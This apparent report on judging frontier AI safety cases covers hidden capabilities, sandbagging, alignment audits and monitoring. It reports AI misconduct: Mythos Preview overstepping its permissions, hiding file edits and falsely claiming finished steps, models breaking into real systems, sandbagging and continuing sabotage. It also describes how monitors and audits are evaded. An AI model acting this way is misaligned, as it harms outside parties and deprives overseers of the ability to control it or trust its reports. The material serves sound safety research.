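Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually cap the number a model can use on each task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports how this cap affects a model's time horizon for hacking tasks, here the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

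A token cap affects long tasks most, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, every model would have failed and appeared incapable of the attack.

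AISI capped the budget because, without a cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. The cap also allows fair comparisons between models. But a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something needs an upper limit on its ability, and a capped test gives only a lower limit.

An attacker also doesn't need much skill to use a larger token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no technical sophistication from the operator. Even the novice in the cyber template, who could hardly build a scaffold, could therefore pay for this improvement.

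More computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But when METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times the usual 8 million tokens on software tasks, the time horizon barely changed. At the growth rate in AISI's hacking tests, it would have become about two and a half times longer. The two groups tested different models on different tasks, and AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget. A reviewer should therefore ask for results at several budgets on the model in question.

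### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around the model. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work can be reused.

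Astra scored 62.7% in one harness with reasoning effort set to "max" and 99.9% in the other with it set to "high". With both harnesses at "max", the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at "low" they were 17.5% and 98.0%. If a safety case had set the threshold for danger at 80%, Astra would have been below it at every setting in the first harness and above it at every setting in the second.

The higher score also cost less to achieve, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so extra spending can't explain it. Higher scores don't come at lower cost with every scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that scores and costs rose together on the same benchmark, though it could not establish that the extra computing caused the gains.

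OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the model's low scores and found that keeping the model's reasoning and compacting its conversations tripled them. A company has much less reason to investigate a low score when its safety case relies on that score than when the score makes its product look bad.

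ARC Prize now reports both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%. The higher score matters for an inability argument because an attacker could presumably use the same features. These games are harmless, so the example shows how much a harness can matter, but not how far any test of a dangerous ability falls short.

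### Models that underperform on purpose

In the cases so far, the model was trying but the evaluators gave it too little help. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability in a test. A better scaffold or a larger budget might then not improve its results at all.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and then asked them to aim for particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging. The experiment does not show that models would sandbag without being asked.

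*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging. A "red team" produced five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The researchers could use the password to confirm that these two still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team had given some models odd habits that might look suspicious. A "blue team" then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

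In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Someone guessing at random would typically get two or three right.

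Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been holding back. But an inability argument depends on how capable the model is, not on why it scored lower before. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

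Training a model to bring out hidden abilities has limits. Training on other tests did not work, so the developer needs correct answers for the ability in question. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers, and both of their sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. A model that had learned to hide its ability in pursuit of its own goal might also be harder to unlock than one that hides it behind a password. They give no general detection rate because they had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game.

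Later work gives little reason to trust detectors more. In experiments on small open models, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, 2026) found that a detector could catch one sandbagging model and miss later versions. They also found that detectors that read models' internal activity flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models.

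Neuropsychologists have a test to detect patients who fake memory problems. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-choice questions right by guessing. A score of 10 is very unlikely by chance and suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small models instructed to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A normal result on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is trying.

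Evaluators can also look for signs of sandbagging in a model's chain of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not strategically underperforming. This evidence is weaker for models whose reasoning OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally exposed to grading during training. Models that hide their goals rather than their skills raise a separate problem for alignment arguments.

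### Turning the doubt into a probability

A reviewer can allow for the elicitation gap by checking how far the measurement is below the danger threshold. If a developer measures a time horizon of 10 hours and would consider 40 hours dangerous, the safety margin is the threshold divided by the measurement, or 4. This ratio makes sense for time horizons but not for percentage scores, since a model that scores 60% can't double its score.

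Let G be the model's true capability divided by the measured one. Nobody knows G, but a reviewer can describe a range of plausible values. One simple choice is a lognormal distribution, which means that the natural logarithm of G follows the usual bell curve. If the median of G is 2 and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is s, the probability that the true capability is above a threshold m times the measurement is

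P(G > m) = 1 − Φ((ln m − ln 2) / s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. Setting s to 0.5 puts about two-thirds of the probability between 1.2 and 3.3 times the measurement. For a threshold 4 times the measurement, the expression in brackets is (1.386 − 0.693) / 0.5, or about 1.39, and the probability is 8.3%. For a threshold 8 times the measurement, the expression is about 2.77 and the probability is 0.28%.

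These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the median or the spread for a dangerous capability, and the answer depends heavily on the spread:

| Spread of the logarithm | Threshold 4 times the measurement | Threshold 8 times the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28% | about 1 in 70 million |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.28% |
| 0.66 | 14.7% | 1.8% |
| 1.0 | 24.4% | 8.3% |

The spread of 0.66 comes from METR's measurement of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If this is a 95% interval, measurement noise alone gives a spread of about 0.66. A reviewer who also wants a spread of 0.5 for doubts about elicitation can combine the two, if they are independent, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With the combined spread of about 0.83, the chance that the model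 is over the threshold is about 20% for a margin of 4 and 4.7% for a margin of 8.

The median matters as much as the spread. If the developer tested with a cap of 2.5 million tokens but attackers could use 50 million, AISI's results suggest a median of about 7. With the original spread of 0.5, the model would then have an 87% chance of being over the 4-times threshold and a 39% chance of being over the 8-times one. A developer can remove most of this problem by testing with the larger budget.

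The very small figures in the table are the least reliable, because they assume that the bell curve is accurate far from its centre, and sandbagging could make it badly wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model sandbagged and, if it did, a 50% chance that its true ability is over the threshold. This adds 0.5% to the probability, so the 0.28% for a margin of 8 becomes about 0.78%. Doubling the margin to 16 would reduce the 0.28% to about 0.002%, but would barely reduce the 0.5% from sandbagging. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more from fine-tuning the model on the test than from widening the margin.

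P(¬A), the probability that the argument is flawed, includes both the chance that elicitation missed too much and the chance of the mistakes covered by the starting range of 1% to 10%. If the two are independent, a starting value of 5% and an 8.3% chance that elicitation missed too much give a combined probability of about 13%.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", in which developers put protective measures in place before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Some developers' policies address the same problem by setting a standard for elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that calls for fine-tuning, better prompts and whichever tools work best, with resources extrapolated to those of the attackers in each threat model. The review scored this requirement 75% and wanted more detail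 on the resources attackers might have and the computing used for fine-tuning. The quoted passage doesn't specify how far below the threshold a measurement has to be.

Margins shrink as developers release better models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that METR found the time horizon for software tasks had doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. If horizons double every four months, a margin of 4 lasts eight months and a margin of 8 lasts a year.

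This calculation treats the measurement as the true capability. In the illustrative example, the median true capability is already twice the measurement, so it would reach the 4-times threshold after only four months. A successor tested in the same way at that point would have a margin of 2 and a 50% chance of being over the threshold, up from 8.3%. If the original margin had been 8, the chance would rise from 0.28% to 8.3% after four months and 50% after eight.

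The measured rate of progress also depends on elicitation. AISI found that the trend in hacking horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons that double every four months instead grew 60% faster, they would double every two and a half months, and a fourfold margin would last five months instead of eight.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such projections greatly exaggerate progress. He cites OpenAI data on its own staff's research tasks, in which the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If real attacks are as messy as real research, margins may last longer than the benchmarks suggest. But the data cover only four months at one company and reflect how people happened to use the models, not the most that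 anyone could get out of them, so a developer would need better evidence to justify a smaller margin.

METR has expressed a margin in months instead of as a multiple. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the time horizon aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. With a doubling every 4.2 months, the horizon would grow about 2.7-fold in that time. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough, and it relied partly on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation. Because such a margin covers a fixed period, a reviewer can tell when the developer has to test again.

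However, the next test may not be able to establish a new margin. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If a measurement has no upper limit, as with METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody can calculate a margin, and a developer would have to replace the inability argument with one about safeguards or alignment.

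## Judging the evidence that a model is aligned

A developer that can no longer show that its model is too weak to do harm may argue instead that the model would not choose to. The main evidence for this is usually an alignment assessment, in which people and AI tools put the model in tempting or difficult situations and look for bad behaviour. If they find nothing serious, either the model is aligned or they missed its misalignment.

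Two numbers determine how likely a miss is. The prior, p, is the probability that the model is misaligned before anyone sees the result. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the assessment finds the problem if the model has one. If an aligned model always passes, the probability that a model with a clean result is misaligned is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the model is misaligned and passes, and the denominator is the chance that it passes, whether or not it is aligned.

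Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and 5% of them are misaligned. An assessment that detects 80% of misaligned models catches 40 of the 50 and passes the other 10, along with all 950 aligned models. So 10 of the 960 models that pass, or 1.0%, are misaligned. That figure falls to 0.26% if the detection rate is 95% and rises to 2.6% if it is 50%.

Much of the final confidence comes from the prior. With a prior of 5%, the odds that the model is aligned are 19 to 1 before the assessment begins. A clean result at a detection rate of 80% multiplies them by five, to 95 to 1, and at 50% it only doubles them. The table gives the probability of misalignment after a clean result for three priors:

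| Prior | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

Suppose one reader initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. If an assessment finds no misalignment, and both agree that it detects 80% of misaligned models, their estimates of the risk can still differ more than twentyfold.

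The formula slightly overstates how much a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment, because aligned models sometimes fail the audit. If auditors wrongly failed a fifth of aligned models, a clean result would leave a 1.3% chance of misalignment instead of 1.0%, given a 5% prior probability of misalignment and an 80% detection rate.

### Where a prior could come from

Nobody has measured how often training produces a misaligned frontier model. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic starts from a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not produce a model with coherent misaligned goals, meaning bad goals that the model pursues consistently across situations. It doesn't put a number on this belief, which is based partly on earlier Claude models showing no warning signs in heavy use.

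A short record of aligned models puts only a loose limit on the misalignment rate. If a developer had released ten models and all ten were aligned, a misalignment rate of up to about 26% would still be consistent with that record at the 95% level. A reader who wants to start from a 5% chance that a new model is misaligned therefore needs other reasons. The developer's evidence that its earlier models were aligned also comes only from tests and monitoring much like those it uses on the new one. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle behave well for months after release to avoid any risk of discovery, but it considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 because they were so bad at keeping secrets.

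Knowledge of the training process can also lower the prior probability of misalignment. Some misalignment should leave traces in the training data, for instance when the process rewards cheating and the model learns to cheat, or when it rewards a small fault that grows into a worse one. But watching the training data does little to rule out misalignment that would leave no trace there. A model might keep a bad habit from its early training on internet text, learn the wrong lesson from examples that each look harmless, or hide its misalignment by behaving well in training.

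Anthropic tested part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks (ways to earn the reward without doing the task). That part flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for staff to treat them as a severe problem. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of the hacks to escape notice. None fell below that level when the model had one attempt at each, but about 40% did when it could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers this second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

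Using this evidence both to lower the prior and to raise the detection rate counts it twice. The same applies to the good record of earlier models.

### Exercises with planted flaws

The most direct way to estimate d is to build models with known flaws and see whether auditors find them. Anthropic has done this several times with the kinds of audit it uses before release:

| Planted flaw | Models | Found |
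|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned and to be hard to catch | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, given odd behaviours through its instructions | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned through variants of the normal training process | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic openly | 3 | 3 |
| A model trained to put bugs in code only after several sessions with the same memory file | 1 | 0 |

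Altogether the auditors found 15 of the 19 models, or 79%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 94%. If the prior probability of misalignment is 5%, those limits imply a probability between 0.3% and 2.4% after a clean result. Adding up such different exercises is crude, and the details of each one matter more than the total.

Human investigators examined the Haiku model. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, one of their methods was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own, because the simulated user sometimes revealed things the assistant would not. An automated auditor examined the ten Sonnet 3.5 models without human help. One of the three it missed deliberately did weak research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. Deliberately weak research is one of the six ways Anthropic thinks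 a model might do harm.

The four Sonnet 4 models were easier to detect than the score suggests. The auditor rated each one as less aligned than a matching baseline model, but a developer assessing a new model has no baseline it knows to be clean. A brief human review found alarming deception in all four. It also found some concerning behaviour in the baselines, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them.

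*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test on the Sonnet 4.5 models. The test included two harmless models, and the auditors flagged neither. The three saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that tries to conceal its aims.

The model with the memory file is probably the most informative example of a well-hidden flaw. It behaved normally in any single session, so the audit never triggered the bad behaviour. Anthropic replies that its own staff did not use models in a way that would trigger it either, and that its monitoring of real use catches the behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion about Mythos Preview, but it relies on the monitors, not the audit, and holds only until staff start using a tool that resembles the trigger.

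Results also depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess when asked. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier for an AI investigator to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and more training against confession made auditing harder. Nobody knows which of these a naturally misaligned model would resemble, so a detection rate measured on one kind of planted flaw may not apply to such a model.

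Auditors can also work from records of what a model did. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a neutral team chose ten open questions in AI safety research, and a red team ran the experiments, sabotaging some of them. Each auditor received the full record of one project without knowing whether it had been sabotaged, and the auditors often had trouble telling. Developers who use AI models to do safety research and then check the logs could miss sabotage in the same way.

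Some kinds of misalignment are easier to detect than others, which a single detection rate doesn't show. Auditors have many chances to notice bad goals that influence most of what a model does, but a model that misbehaves only in a few unusual situations may behave well in every test. Suppose the pervasive kind has a prior probability of 1% and a detection rate of 95%, while the narrow kind has a prior of 4% and a detection rate of 50%. After a clean result, the total probability of misalignment is about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the narrow kind. Anthropic regards the pervasive kind as more dangerous, so the remaining risk is less severe than the total suggests, though one bad act at the wrong moment might still be enough to cause serious harm.

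Bigger exercises would help, but by the rule of three, a developer would have to plant about 300 flaws and find every one to show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is above 99%. The planted flaws would still have to resemble the real ones.

### What the 24-hour window missed

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours of alignment testing before letting staff use it as an agent inside the company, which it had never done before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that several teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They ran a large automated audit, then repeated it while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys. The model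 refused, and in one case told the user about a malicious instruction it had received. The teams found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use.

The most concerning behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. It published internal material on a public web page against a user's wishes. In another case it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model.

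The test had several problems. The automated auditor had difficulty faking the very long sessions in which the behaviour occurred, and some of the behaviour was so rare that finding it would have taken far more sessions. Restricting access to a small group kept the company safe, but fewer people tried the model, and in fewer ways. The short deadline encouraged the teams to look for blatant failures.

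The assessment window picked up early signs of related problems, including the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps when it hadn't, and Anthropic plans to repeat the assessment. The teams mainly asked whether the model had hidden bad goals, and Anthropic still believes that it had none, since the incidents looked like reckless attempts to finish a task. But a reader who took the clean result as evidence that the model would not cause trouble inside the company would have been wrong. The detection rate for reckless behaviour in long sessions was evidently low.

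Later models have caused similar surprises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in separate tests by AISI, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

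### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. This may change how the model behaves, which can sharply lower the detection rate. Suppose an assessment would catch 95% of misaligned models that don't notice the test, but none that notice it and behave well because of it. If a fifth of misaligned models did this, the overall detection rate would fall to 76%, and at a prior of 5% the probability of misalignment after a clean result would rise from 0.26% to 1.2%. If half of them did, the probability would be 2.7%.

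A model may recognise that it is in a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language, applied just before the model replies. About 29% of test conversations contained signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Among individual replies in the tests, 7.6% showed test awareness, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were unclear. In 465 transcripts of real coding work by staff, only about 0.3% of replies showed test awareness.

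The rate was particularly high in some of the scenarios that matter most, such as those where the model faces shutdown or has great freedom in a high-stakes job. The model's scores in these scenarios were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere. However, the method is new, and a second way of measuring awareness agreed with it only weakly.

To find out whether the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, Anthropic compared its internal activity on prompts in which an agent recognises a test with its activity on matching prompts in which the agent doesn't. It then dampened the difference while running the audit. An early version of the model became moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions. Deception, power-seeking and attempts at self-preservation changed little, and even with dampening the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6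 did without it. This is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview was not hiding severe misalignment during the tests. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, nobody has shown that dampening would expose a model that was hiding something. Anthropic also did not use dampening in its most realistic tests.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of Claude models in 297 scenarios where the model works as a research agent inside an AI company. No model began sabotage on its own. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of unprompted sabotage, and only for situations like those tested. AISI also gave the models work in which a previous agent had already begun sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and the newer Opus 4.7 never did. When the earlier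 agent's reasoning had mentioned the sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning did not match its visible output in 65% of cases.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that all the models, when asked, could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from records of its own staff's real use of Claude Code. This doesn't prove that they noticed during the test, when nobody had asked. If they did notice, whether the test is still a fair sample of their behaviour depends on what made them suspicious. An odd task would make a model suspicious in real use too, so the sample would still be fair. But if a fake-looking computer system gives the test away, the model may behave differently on a real one.

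Evaluators can make tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two changes to Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays everyone and everything in it while the tested model responds. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 95% of Petri transcripts were rated less realistic than matching records of real use. With the first change, the auditor produces several possible next steps and a copy of the tested model picks the most realistic one. With the second, the auditor runs in the same software that real users have. Both changes narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

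In the worst case, evaluation awareness makes alignment test results unusable as evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

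Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes "Hacker Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks and joined in when the researchers simulated the attack on Hugging Face. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

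Hacker Opus would presumably have passed a standard alignment test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also cites an Anthropic checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) that was strongly inclined to join a simulated Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not identify that checkpoint as severely misaligned. The two accounts may concern the same model, so a reader shouldn't count them as two separate misses.

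### Why answers to questionnaires say little about behaviour

When an alignment test asks a model what it would do, the right answer may be obvious. In one benchmark, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare these tests to personality questionnaires. An extraversion questionnaire is useful to psychologists only because people who score highly tend to behave in an extraverted way. Relying on such tests for AI models would similarly require showing that a bare model's answers predict what it does once software gives it tools and memory, and that its behaviour in a few situations predicts its behaviour across the range of real ones.

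An agent has to sort through far more information than a questionnaire supplies, and it has many more possible actions. A questionnaire usually ends after one answer, while an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. The agent's software also shapes how it reasons and plans. The test works only if the model can predict its own behaviour and reports it honestly, which is in doubt if the model might be deceptive.

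*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an experiment in which, on one measure, the same scaffold raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. If scaffolds affect models this differently, testing the bare model can't replace testing the product. A developer should therefore state exactly which model and software it tested, and limit its claim to that combination.

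In the formula, a questionnaire's detection rate is close to zero for a model that knows the right answers but behaves differently. The questionnaire can still identify a model that openly endorses harm.

### Evidence from real use and from inside the model

Developers have evidence from real use, which a model can't correctly dismiss as a test. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily before its release, and the company treats the evidence from this use as its main answer to evaluation awareness. Its monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000.

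These rates are only as reliable as the monitors. In tests, the current monitors flagged 93% of the runs in which Mythos Preview had succeeded at a secret side task, and all the invented transcripts of dangerous behaviour. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking an earlier version and found a strategy that it almost never caught. The current monitors do no better against that strategy. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to find such a strategy by itself, because it doesn't know how the monitors work.

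A second stage discards about 95% of what the monitors flag and passes roughly 30 summaries a week to a researcher. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts of simulated attacks into a day's traffic, four reached the researcher. In two real incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's computers. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a person through this route.

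Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can provide evidence that a model can't easily fake by behaving well. When early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done, Anthropic found internal activity associated with concealment and manipulation, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. In one episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to an estimation problem and reported a range deliberately wide enough to avoid suspicion. Its internal activity indicated cheating.

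This partly answers Seth and Sankarapu's objection that behaviour alone can't reveal a hidden objective. But the researchers already knew from the transcripts that something was wrong in these episodes, so the successes don't show how often the tools would find a problem without any other clue. The tools also give conflicting results. In one case, one tool indicated that the model was thinking about its grader, while another found no sign of it.

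Ordinary testing sometimes stops a bad model from being released. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

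OpenAI gave up a flagship release because of its alignment tests, which counts against the suspicion that developers' tests are a formality. But this is one success, and nobody can calculate the tests' detection rate without knowing how many bad models passed. The faults were also visible in the model's ordinary behaviour, and testers could compare it with a recent predecessor.

OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more training. A developer that retrains and retests a model until it passes may lower its own detection rate. If a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing each assessment, and retraining changes its behaviour without fixing the misalignment, its chance of passing at least one of three is about 49%. The detection rate therefore falls from 80% for one assessment to about 51% for three. Repeated attempts lower the detection rate less if the developer keeps some tests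 out of the process. Anthropic reports that it looks for the cause of a problem, builds a separate small test to work on it, and does not train against its audits or monitors. It does change the training in response to what they reveal, so they influence the model indirectly.

Outsiders could check claims that a model is aligned, but these reviewers often depend on what the developer tells them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review for METR used only Anthropic's own report.

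### Alignment and inability arguments compared

AISI considers testing whether a model will misbehave a much harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. One reason is that evaluators can push a capability test towards the worst case by giving the model more computing time or fine-tuning it on the task, but they have no similar way to bring out a model's hidden intentions. If they trained a model to misbehave, they would learn that it can be taught to, but not whether it would have misbehaved without the training.

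An inability argument can also have a safety margin, but an alignment score doesn't measure how far a model is from causing a disaster. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model so far, but that is a ranking, and the company still judged the model riskier than its predecessors.

One success at a dangerous task refutes the claim that a model can't do it, but almost every alignment assessment finds some bad behaviour, and a reviewer has to decide whether it matters. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview ignored instructions to get past obstacles, but didn't think this was connected to any hidden goal. That may well be correct, but it is harder to establish or refute than a claim of inability.

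One clear advantage of alignment arguments is that ordinary use constantly provides evidence for them. A developer can watch millions of real tasks for signs of bad intent, but those tasks rarely test whether a model could help build a weapon. Alignment arguments also look viable in the illustrative figures. With a 5% prior probability of misalignment, a clean assessment left a probability between 0.26% and 2.6%, while a capability measurement left a chance between 0.28% and 8.3% that the model was over the danger threshold.

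The alignment evidence for Mythos Preview relies partly on the model being poor at keeping secrets. In one of Anthropic's tests, investigators could eventually get a password out of it, as they could with every recent Claude model. In another, it had to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, and it succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length. Earlier models scored about zero. As this ability improves, alignment assessments will become less likely to detect misalignment, even if the assessments stay the same.

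Evidence that a model lacks a capability also carries over to other models better than evidence that it is aligned. If a model can't do something even with expert help, a weaker one trained in the same way probably can't either. But alignment depends so much on the details of late training that a small change may undo it. Anthropic therefore expects to repeat its analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change its assessment of the risk.

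## Working out the lowest risk the case can support

A reviewer who has checked a safety case for mistakes, untested dangers, hidden abilities and bad intentions has a list of doubts. To turn the list into a risk estimate, the reviewer combines the doubts into P(¬A), the chance that the argument is flawed, and multiplies it by P(X|¬A), the risk of catastrophe if it is. The product, called the error term, is the lowest risk the case can support.

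### Assurance 2.0 applied to the cyber template

Barrett and colleagues tried the first half of this calculation on part of the cyber template. They used Assurance 2.0, a three-stage method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and checking safety cases for critical systems of all kinds.

The developer begins with a positive case, a chain of steps from the evidence up to the top claim. Each step has to be logically valid, which usually means writing down an unstated assumption. Suppose that monitors detect a new type of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the company takes the model offline within one more. The whole process is certain to finish within seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Assurance 2.0 calls such an assumption a side-claim, and a reviewer can challenge it once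 it is written down.

In the second stage, people search for defeaters. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The third stage deals with residual doubts, the minor ones that nobody could remove. The developer has to assess the risk each one leaves and decide whether to accept it.

Reviewers calculate a probability only after searching the argument for flaws. A reviewer who knows of a serious unrepaired flaw shouldn't put P(¬A) at 10% or 20%, because the argument has already failed. P(¬A) covers flaws that a thorough search may have missed and doubts that it left open.

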